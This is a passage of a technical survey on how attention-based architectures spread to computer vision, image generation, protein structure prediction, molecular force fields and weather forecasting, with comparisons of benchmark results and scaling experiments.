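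Only two steps use the fact that an image is two-dimensional: cutting it into patches and stretching the grid of position vectors to fit larger images. The network has to learn all other spatial relations from examples, and it did learn many of them. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the early layers gave nearly all their weight to nearby patches, much as a convolution would.

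### The effect of more data

Learning spatial structure takes many examples. The team pretrained ViTs and ResNets on three labelled image collections of increasing size, then fine-tuned and tested them on ImageNet. With ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, the ResNets did best, and the large ViT did worse than the smaller one. With the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, the two ViTs performed about equally. The larger ViTs showed their full benefit only with the 303 million images of JFT-300M, where they outperformed the ResNets.

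These collections differ in content as well as size, so the team also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with the same settings. A small ViT was much less accurate than a slightly slower 50-layer ResNet when both were trained on 9 million images, but more accurate when they were trained on 90 million or more.

The team also pretrained 18 networks on JFT-300M and measured how accuracy varied with compute. ViTs needed a quarter to a half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five test sets. Hybrids, which feed the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, did slightly better than pure ViTs at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models. This surprised the team, who thought convolution's local processing might help at any size.

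The largest ViT reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet after about 2,500 core-days of pretraining on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The best large ResNet pretrained on the same images had reached 87.54 percent after about 9,900 core-days. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that the training schedule and optimiser also affect these compute totals. Google published the code, but JFT-300M was an in-house collection, so outsiders could use the design but could not repeat the experiment that favoured it most. The best result with public data was 85.30 percent, from a model that a standard eight-core cloud machine could train in about 30 days.

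### Convolution catches up

The ResNets in these comparisons were a lightly modified 2015 design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how well a convolutional network could perform with the other changes that had arrived alongside attention. They started with a 50-layer ResNet that scored 76.1 percent on ImageNet and first retrained it with a recipe developed for vision transformers, which included 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and heavier distortion of the training images. This raised the score to 78.8 percent with no change to the architecture.

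They then copied features of transformers one at a time while keeping computation roughly constant. Cutting the image into non-overlapping patches at the start added 0.1 points. Using filters that each process a single channel and widening the network added 1.0. Keeping only one non-linear function per block, as a transformer does, added 0.7. The finished network, ConvNeXt, contained no attention and scored 82.0, compared with 81.3 for Swin-T, a transformer of similar size that restricts attention to local windows. Nearly half of ConvNeXt's 5.9-point improvement over the original ResNet came from the training recipe.

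ConvNeXt normally shrinks the image in stages, while a ViT keeps the same resolution throughout. To compare only their building blocks, "A ConvNet for the 2020s" also tests versions of ConvNeXt that keep a constant resolution and match ViTs in number of parameters and amount of computation.

| Parameters | ViT accuracy on ImageNet | ConvNeXt accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 79.8% | 79.7% |
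| 87 million | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| About 305 million | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The ViT scores come from other teams' training runs, so the small differences mean little. These networks were also trained only on ImageNet, while the case for transformers depended on training with much larger datasets.

Smith, Brock and colleagues made the missing comparison in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They pretrained NFNet, a family of convolutional networks from about the same time as ViT, on JFT-4B, a Google collection of roughly 4 billion labelled images. They tuned simple settings such as the learning rate but did not change the architecture. For the ViTs, they used published accuracies and estimated the pretraining time on the same type of chip.

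| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is imperfect because the ViTs had trained on JFT-3B, a slightly smaller collection, and the NFNets were optimised for this chip and lose some of their speed on others. Still, Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs outperform pretrained convolutional networks when compared fairly. They did acknowledge that ViTs have a practical advantage, since similar components can process several kinds of data.

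On image classification, a well-designed convolutional network with a modern training recipe could match most of what attention contributed. The large savings of 2020 were relative to ResNets. Transformers spread through vision anyway, probably in large part because of the practical advantage that Smith and colleagues mentioned.

### Backbones in 2026

In 2023, three years after ViT, Smith and colleagues wrote that ViTs had increasingly replaced convolutional networks. As of 2026, ViTs are the usual choice in multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Most of these models contain a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors for the language model to process along with the text tokens. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats a ViT of about 400 million parameters as representative of recent advanced systems.

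Developers differ in how they train the encoder. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an on-device model with a 50-layer ViT of 1.8 billion parameters, whose weights stay frozen while the rest of the model trains. The model cuts a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 patches and merges them into 256 tokens. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that starts from SigLIP, a ViT already trained to match images with captions, and is adapted to accept images at their original resolution. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's ViT from scratch together with the language model.

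A few developers have dropped the encoder and pass patches almost directly to the language model. Google did this in a version of Gemma 4, and Thinking Machines Lab in Inkling. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder again, with 292 million parameters.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested these arrangements by training every model from scratch on the same data with the same total compute. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, the version with an encoder answered 44.4 percent of visual questions correctly, and the version without one answered 39.0 percent. The gap was widest on questions about text and charts in images (38.2 against 25.2). Adding the encoder's 400 million parameters to the shared network instead did not help, and the score stayed below 39. Putting them in the first eight layers and reserving them for image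 tokens gave a score of 45.0, but the same number of reserved parameters in the last eight layers gave only 35.1.

Images and text can therefore share a block design more easily than they can share weights. Across models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, those without an encoder needed about three times the compute to match those with one. The exception was a model without an encoder but with a more elaborate patch step, like Inkling's, which matched the models with an encoder when images measured 640 by 640 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Pretraining the encoder separately gave no advantage when total compute was equal.

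The same experiments cast doubt on ImageNet as a measure of encoder quality. Longer pretraining raised an encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4 to 84.4 percent without improving the finished multimodal model's answers about images. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with each of three language models and found that the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on an encoder's outputs had a rank correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with the multimodal model's performance. The ties between ViTs and convolutional networks on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence of how they would compare inside a current multimodal system.

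### Which language-model refinements carry over

For about five years, vision models adopted few improvements from language models, although a shared architecture should make this possible. *ViT-5*, the February 2026 redesign mentioned earlier, describes the core of the ViT as largely unchanged since 2020, even in recent encoders such as SigLIP 2 and the one in Qwen3-VL. The designers of ViT-5 combined seven refinements, then undid each one separately. The table gives some of the results for the 87-million-parameter model.

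| Version of ViT-5 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 84.16% |
| Without query-key normalisation | 84.05% |
| With the older LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm | 84.00% |
| Without rotary positions | 83.95% |
| Without LayerScale | 83.86% |
| With SwiGLU | 83.70% |

Differences of a tenth of a point could be chance, but undoing any of the refinements lowered accuracy at all three model sizes tested. Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys before the network compares them, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. Its main benefit was more stable training, without sudden jumps in the loss.

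Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the patch's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two patches are. They also help a model handle image sizes it wasn't trained on. ViT-5, trained on 224-by-224 images, lost no noticeable accuracy on images up to 512 pixels wide, while an older ViT with only absolute positions deteriorated quickly.

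The designers also kept absolute position vectors, arguing that a network with only rotary positions cannot distinguish an image from one with its patches in mirrored order. This argument seems too strong, since rotating a key clockwise generally gives a different dot product with the same query than rotating it anticlockwise. The designers expect little effect on classification, so the case for using both kinds of position is weaker than the case for adding rotary ones.

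SwiGLU failed only in combination with LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a small learned factor before the residual addition. Without LayerScale, SwiGLU raised accuracy from 83.86 to 83.94 percent. With LayerScale, it lowered accuracy from 84.16 to 83.70 percent. The team attributes the drop to both devices suppressing some entries of the vectors, and together suppressing too many. It tested this only in models of up to 449 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

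The team also copied whole language-model configurations into a larger ViT. The original ViT scored 84.85 percent, Llama's settings 85.73, Gemma 3's 85.75 and ViT-5's own 86.00. The designers emphasise that the language-model settings fall short of ViT-5's, but copying Llama's settings still gave about three quarters of the gain over the original ViT, without selecting anything specifically for vision.

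### The Diffusion Transformer

A network that generates images needs a different output and a different loss, but it can use the same blocks. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes an example x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, typically to 1,000, so x_t ranges from an almost clean example to almost pure noise. The network predicts ε from x_t and t, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of the noise.

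Until 2022 the network in the leading diffusion models was a U-Net, built mainly from residual convolutional blocks with some attention in between. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced it with a design based on the ViT, the Diffusion Transformer (DiT). It works in these steps:

1. A separately trained convolutional autoencoder compresses a 256-by-256 colour image, or 196,608 numbers, into a 32-by-32 grid with four values at each position, or 4,096 numbers. This compressed version is called a latent.
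2. The program adds noise to the latent and cuts it into patches, by default 2 by 2 in the best model, which gives 256 tokens. Each token receives a position encoding.
3. Transformer blocks process the tokens, given the step t and a label for the desired content.
4. A final layer turns each token back into a patch of predicted noise.
5. When generation is complete, the other half of the autoencoder converts the clean latent into pixels.

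The step and the label enter through the normalisation. Each stage of the block computes

y = x + α F(γ Norm(x) + β)

where F is attention or the feed-forward network, and a small network calculates the vectors α, β and γ from t and the label. Training starts with α at zero, so every block initially passes its input through unchanged, as in the residual networks described earlier. After 400,000 training steps, this method had nearly halved the error of a version that supplied the step and label as two extra tokens.

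That error is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The largest DiT reached 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model, a U-Net that needed slightly less calculation per pass. Peebles and Xie trained the DiT for 7 million steps, but it had already reached 2.55 after 2.35 million. They kept the training settings of an earlier U-Net almost unchanged, so special tuning does not explain the result.

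Across 12 diffusion transformers (DiTs), FID improved with more computation per pass, whether the increase came from a larger network or from smaller patches. Extra denoising steps did not make up for less computation per pass. A smaller DiT running 1,000 steps used five times as much computation per image as the largest one running 128, yet its FID was still worse (25.9 against 23.7).

Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's inductive bias is not crucial for diffusion. Their system still uses convolution, however, in the autoencoder that compresses the image before attention begins. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore calls the complete system a hybrid.

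The original DiT accepted only ImageNet's class labels, and later designs added text prompts. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two methods. PixArt-α uses cross-attention, in which the image tokens supply the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. MMDiT lets image and text tokens attend to each other but uses separate parameters for each, much like the reserved parameters that helped in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

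Developers adopted the DiT quickly. According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream image generators used U-Nets until about 2023, while OpenAI's video generator Sora and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 are built on the DiT. OpenAI and Stability AI announced both in February 2024, 14 months after Peebles and Xie's paper. *Generative Models* (2026) describes DiTs and their variants as a dominant family and notes that nearly all large image and video generators work on latents.

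Refinements made for language models have since reached image generation too. Replacing the standard ViT blocks in SiT, a successor to DiT, with ViT-5 blocks lowered its FID from 2.06 to 1.84 with the same training settings. The noising formula also works beyond images, since x₀ can be any array of numbers, including the coordinates of atoms or a map of air pressure.

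## Proteins and molecules: how much specialised design is still needed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. The task is to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from the order of the amino acids. Finding one structure by experiment takes months to years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Vision transformers overtook ResNets only with very large training sets, so the limited number of solved structures makes proteins a hard case for a component with few built-in assumptions.

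The field compares methods at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The first AlphaFold, the residual network mentioned earlier, won in 2018. It predicted distances, and a separate optimisation step searched for a shape that matched them. *Before and after AlphaFold2* (2023) gives its summed score as 68.3, against 48.2 for the runner-up.

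AlphaFold 2 was a new network built around attention. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) reports that it scored 244.0 at CASP14 in 2020, compared with 92.1 for the runner-up. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Other researchers had already tried attention on protein sequences, so it reached the field at most three years after the 2017 Transformer.

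### How AlphaFold 2 uses attention

AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position. This alignment contains information about shape, because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. A change in one often works only with a matching change in the other.

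The network then maintains two arrays. The alignment array has a vector for every position in every related sequence. The pair array has a vector for every pair of positions in the target protein, or 147,456 vectors for a protein of 384 amino acids. A block called the Evoformer updates both arrays, and the network stacks 48 of these blocks:

1. Attention runs along the rows and the columns of the alignment array. Within a row, the score between positions i and j becomes q_i·k_j/√d + b_ij, where the network computes b_ij from the pair array. Positions that seem to be related in space therefore exchange more information.
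2. For each pair of columns, the network multiplies the two columns' vectors within each sequence, sums the products over all sequences and adds the result to the pair array. Correlated mutations reach the pair array this way.
3. Two triangle updates make the entries of the pair array more consistent with each other.

The triangle updates address a problem that words and image patches don't have. If position i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 4 from j, then i and j can be at most 9 apart. An ordinary table of pairs could contain 20 for the last distance, and no three-dimensional shape would fit it. In simplified form, the triangle multiplicative update changes the vector for the pair (i, j) by

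Δz_ij = Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk

where a and b are vectors computed from the pair array and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Each pair thus receives information from every triangle it belongs to. The second update, triangle attention, does something similar with attention weights. Neither update imposes the distance rule, but both make it much easier to learn. They are expensive because every pair has to consider every third position. A protein of 384 amino acids has about 57 million such combinations, and doubling its length multiplies the work by eight.

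A structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves them step by step. Its attention also compares points in space, and rotating the whole protein leaves the attention weights unchanged. The complete module is equivariant, so rotating the input by R also rotates the output by R, or f(Rx) = R f(x). The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation, which Jumper and colleagues found markedly improved accuracy.

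### Where the accuracy came from

Many of AlphaFold 2's ingredients came from outside biology. Besides attention and residual connections, the team adopted BERT's training task, in which a network fills in hidden parts of its input. In AlphaFold 2, the hidden parts were amino acids in the alignment. The team also took self-distillation from image recognition. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the final version drew three quarters of its training examples from those predictions and the rest from experimental structures.

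The alignment and pair arrays, the triangle updates and the structure module were specific to proteins. Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, and found that many mechanisms contributed. Networks with only one of the two triangle updates still produced highly accurate structures, though both together worked better. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) later disclosed in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind had also found only a modest effect from removing most of the structure module's complexity.

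Public data mattered at least as much. The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), where laboratories deposit their results. One of the sequence collections, BFD, covered 2.2 billion proteins. Removing BFD at prediction time lowered accuracy on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, removing another collection, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few. It also dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

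Compute was a smaller obstacle, since training took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores. Jumper and colleagues credited the geometric assumptions with letting the network learn efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. That explanation is plausible, and later models, which remove the assumptions one by one, allow a partial test of it.

### Removing the specialised parts

ESMFold, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, replaced the alignment with ESM2, a transformer trained on protein sequences in the way BERT is trained on text. ESM2 learns to fill in hidden amino acids, which requires learning which combinations evolution permits, so its weights hold some of the information that AlphaFold 2 gets from the alignment. Replacing the alignment makes prediction faster and helps with proteins that have few known relatives. ESMFold kept AlphaFold 2's pair array and triangle updates.

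AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, followed in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. The old structure module was designed around amino acids and handled these awkwardly, so Abramson and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion model that removes noise directly from atomic coordinates. The new model has no built-in rotational symmetry. The team instead trained it on randomly rotated structures and found that this was enough. They also cut the blocks that process the alignment from 48 to four, but left the 48 blocks that process the pair array largely unchanged, including their compute-heavy triangle operations.

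AlphaFold 3 was substantially more accurate than strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested. It didn't match the best CASP15 entry for RNA, which had help from human experts, and it still does worse on proteins with few relatives. The diffusion module created a new fault by sometimes predicting a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed structure. To correct this, the developers also trained the model on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, in which such stretches appear as long loops.

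SimpleFold, from Apple, went furthest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the alignment, the pair array, the triangle updates and the equivariant module together. What remains is a stack of standard transformer blocks much like those of the Diffusion Transformer, with rotary positions, query-key normalisation and SwiGLU. As with the image generators, training mixes the true example, here the coordinates x, with noise ε, but by a simpler formula,

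x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

and the network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from noise to structure. Some chemistry survives in an extra loss term for distances between nearby atoms and in reference coordinates for each amino acid.

Wang and colleagues trained six models, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 benchmark and 70 from CASP14. The table gives mean TM-scores, which measure how closely two structures match in overall shape, with 1 being a perfect match.

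| Model | Evolutionary information | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | Language model | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The three large models, AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and SimpleFold, score similarly on the easier CAMEO22 set. On CASP14, ESMFold and SimpleFold, which don't use alignments, score more than 0.12 below AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold scores slightly higher than ESMFold even though it has no triangle operations. This suggests that evolutionary information was harder to replace than specialised geometric components.

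The training objective may also explain part of SimpleFold's deficit. AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 fine-tuned to generate structures from noise, scored only 0.740 on CASP14. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests have a single correct answer, which favours models trained to give one. SimpleFold does better when the task calls for a range of structures. Without extra training, its estimates of how much proteins move correlated with simulations at 0.44 on one measure, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

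SimpleFold, however, still depends heavily on the specialised models it replaces. It encodes sequences with a frozen copy of ESM2, which adds 3 billion parameters. Its largest version was trained on about 9 million structures, of which only some 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. SimpleFold shows that general blocks can learn from the predictions of specialised networks, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have learned protein folding from the PDB alone.

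Developers of leading models still use the specialised parts. In *SeedFold* (2025), a ByteDance team tried making an AlphaFold 3-style model deeper and wider, and found that widening the pair processing helped most. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) describes triangle operations as core to protein structure models. It introduces a substitute for them whose computation grows as L² log L with protein length L, rather than L³.

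General-purpose language models rely even less on specialised design, and their results need careful checking. *Calpha* (2026), which describes one such system, reports an attempt to reproduce BioMatrix, a rival that writes structures as sequences of tokens. Only 24 of BioMatrix's 334 outputs had the right number of tokens. The paper also reports that 271 of the 449 sequences in BioMatrix's published folding test appear exactly in its public fine-tuning data. The public copy of BioMatrix may differ from the one its developers tested, so the failed reproduction isn't conclusive, but the overlap makes the original scores hard to interpret.

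### Molecular energies and forces

Chemists face a related choice when they simulate molecules. A simulation needs the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom, which is the rate at which energy falls as that atom moves:

f_i = −∂E/∂x_i

Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives good values for a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, but takes too long for large systems. Researchers therefore train neural networks on DFT results. When a molecule rotates, its energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with it. For years the best networks were graph networks that guaranteed both. In these networks, each atom exchanges messages only with atoms inside a fixed radius.

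A shortage of data was again the constraint, but it eased in 2025 with the OMol25 dataset, which contains over 100 million DFT calculations (*Platonic Transformers*, 2025). In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) used 4 million of them to train a transformer with the Llama 2 architecture. They removed the position encodings, since the atoms' coordinates are already part of the input, and changed little else. They compared it with eSEN, a leading equivariant graph network, using the same data and about the same training compute.

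| | eSEN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Energy error (meV) | 130 | 118 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9 percent lower than the graph network's, but its force error was 41 percent higher. The transformer ran faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, partly because chips and software are better suited to its dense matrix multiplications, and partly because the graph network reuses its few parameters for every pair of neighbouring atoms.

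The transformer also learned much of the physics that designers usually build in. In its early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly as the inverse square of the distance between them, like the electrostatic force, and became weak at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of graph networks set the cutoff. The training data had included random rotations, and when Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

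The force errors are more worrying than the energy errors because a simulation applies the forces at every step, and a 100-picosecond simulation with half-femtosecond steps has 200,000 of them. Across ten molecules, the transformer still reproduced the distances between atoms better than two versions of eSEN did, measured against a larger graph network. But it predicts forces directly, and nothing ensures that these forces are the slope of any energy function, so the total energy in a simulation can drift. Fine-tuning the transformer to compute forces from its predicted energy solved this for the five molecules tested, but made training less stable.

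### The case for built-in symmetry

A comparison at one compute budget can't show which design will win with more. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured how the error L falls as compute C grows, for four graph networks trained on 34 million molecules from OMol25. Each followed a power law,

L = F · C^(−γ)

and the exponent γ differed between architectures. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

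| Network | Geometric information | γ | Error after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No symmetry built in | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

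If these exponents hold, the advantage of building in symmetry grows with scale, contrary to the usual expectation that big models can learn such structure on their own. Training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking symmetry did not improve its exponent. Randomly rotating the training data helped when the network was trained on the same molecules many times, but eSEN's lead still grew.

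Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left plain transformers out of their comparison because training became unstable when they enlarged one. Their unconstrained network passes messages on a graph, so its poor scaling exponent may not apply to attention. The four designs also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that stay fixed under rotation, yet it scales better than EGNN, perhaps because its messages involve four atoms at once. The clearest support for their view comes from a single architecture, eSEN, whose exponent improved as they gave it higher-order features. All the models fitted on a single graphics processor, and the team did not test whether the trend continues in larger ones.

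Earlier evidence was mixed too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) for the finding that, on a different geometric task, ordinary networks trained on rotated data can match equivariant ones given enough compute.

Results from 2026 support both general and specialised designs. *Zatom-1* (2026), which presents a transformer for molecules and materials, also tests a rotation-equivariant version, which learned faster and scored higher on molecules. Because both versions are transformers, the comparison helps show what built-in rotational symmetry adds. *EquiformerV3* (2026) continues a line of transformers with this symmetry built in.

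A month before EquiformerV3, however, an attention model called AllScAIP reached the best published accuracy on OMol25 with few built-in assumptions. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) concludes that models can largely learn rotational symmetry given enough data and parameters. In simulations, AllScAIP also reproduced measured densities and heats of vaporisation.

The remaining symmetry errors may be tolerable in practice. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) tested PET, a graph network built from transformer components without symmetry constraints, and found that such errors did not limit its accuracy. A graphics processor could hold 2 to 14 times as many atoms with PET as with equivariant models at the same numerical precision. Users who need exact symmetry can average PET's predictions over many rotations, but each rotation requires another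 run of the model.

Built-in symmetry is evidently no longer necessary for top accuracy with millions of training examples. It may still be better with less data, and the evidence on scaling is too narrow to rule out an advantage with more data. PET and several other successful designs drop the symmetry but keep the molecular graph, so a field can discard one assumption and still benefit from another.

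### Rebuilding AlphaFold in the open

Other groups could reproduce these systems from published designs, but how much they had to rebuild depended on what DeepMind released. After CASP14, the outline of AlphaFold 2 was public but its code was not. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used that outline to develop RoseTTAFold, which passes information between sequence, pair distances and coordinates. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper, and describes RoseTTAFold's accuracy as approaching AlphaFold 2's. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, however, RoseTTAFold scored 0.654 on CASP14, compared with 0.845 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold2 narrowed the gap in 2023, scoring 0.802.

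DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained weights and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. The OpenFold project wrote its own training code and retrained the network from scratch, which let researchers study how the network learns and adapt it to new data. The project's paper appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2024.

AlphaFold 3 was less open. DeepMind published the paper in May 2024 without code, then released the code in November and made the weights available on request for non-commercial use. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) lists separate terms for the parameters and for the model's outputs. Companies that wanted such a model therefore needed a reproduction, and several groups built one from the published description.

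| Reproduction | Original | Date | What its developers had to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 | July 2021 | Architecture, training and weights, from an outline |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold 2 | 2024 (journal paper) | Training code, training data and weights |
| Chai-1, Boltz-1 | AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Architecture, data preparation and weights |
| Protenix | AlphaFold 3 | 2025 | Architecture, data preparation and weights |
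| OpenFold3 | AlphaFold 3 | October 2025 (preview) | Architecture, data preparation and weights |

*OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) gives the date for OpenFold3. The first reproductions of AlphaFold 3 took less than eight months. This was possible because the PDB and the sequence databases are public, so these groups had the same access to them as DeepMind. Researchers have also used reproductions as starting points for models with new abilities. For example, Boltz-2, from 2025, predicts both where a small molecule binds to a protein and how strongly.

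### The best systems in late 2026

The results of the most recent contest, CASP17, were announced in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Xinhua news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the structure of single proteins and of immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidates. Searching for related sequences therefore still helps at the top of the field, and combining existing predictors can beat relying on one.

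For most biologists, access matters more than a contest ranking. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predicted structures for free. ESMFold2, a successor to ESMFold, had produced another large open atlas in spring 2026 (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). By August, DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, and outside researchers were already carrying the work forward (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*).

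Drug discovery is less open. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced that its Drug Design Engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. The company keeps the system private, so other groups cannot build on its weights or find out how much of the gain came from architecture and how much from data.

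## Weather: from research model to daily forecasts

Like protein researchers, weather forecasters had a large public archive before attention reached their field. They also had a method that worked well, numerical weather prediction, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the physical equations for it step by step on a supercomputer. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES takes about an hour on 11,664 processor cores to produce a ten-day forecast, according to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). By the end of 2022, two neural networks of quite different design had lower average errors than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. In February 2025, ECMWF put its own neural network into daily operation.

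### What forecasters already had

A forecast has to start from a complete description of the atmosphere, which no set of instruments provides. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre fills the gaps by combining an earlier short-range forecast with the latest observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. This procedure is called data assimilation, and its result is called an analysis. To make ERA5, its reanalysis, ECMWF ran one fixed version of this system over decades of old observations, so differences between years don't come from software upgrades. ERA5 contains hourly values at grid points 0.25 degrees apart, about 28 km at the equator.

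Forecasters also agreed on how to measure errors. The most common measure is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √( Σ w_i (f_i − y_i)² / Σ w_i )

where f_i is the forecast at grid point i, y_i is the analysis for the same time, and w_i is the cosine of the latitude, because grid points crowd together near the poles. A shared benchmark, WeatherBench, supplied ready-made data and scores. Snell (2026), in *TIGGE at 20*, describes an international archive that has let researchers compare forecasts from different centres for two decades. Developers of new models took their physics-based baselines from it. And a five-day forecast can be scored after five days, whereas protein researchers wait two years between CASP contests.

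### Pangu-Weather: the atmosphere as a three-dimensional image

In *Pangu-Weather* (2022), Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei adapted the Vision Transformer to atmospheric data. They described the weather with five variables at each of 13 heights and four at the surface, or 69 numbers at each of about a million grid points. Each upper-air patch covers 4 by 4 grid points and two heights. Adding a layer of surface patches gives 8 × 360 × 181 = 521,280 tokens.

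Full attention between that many tokens would require about 272 billion scores per head in each layer. The network restricts attention to windows of at most 144 tokens, which reduces the number to about 75 million. It shifts the windows by half their width from one layer to the next so information can cross their borders.

The main adaptation to the Earth is a learned term B in the attention formula:

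softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B) V

An image transformer that computes attention within windows normally uses the same position bias, B, in every window. Pangu-Weather uses a different B for each band of latitude and height, because the true distance between neighbouring tokens shrinks towards the poles, and typical winds and temperatures change with altitude. Within each band, B is the same at all longitudes.

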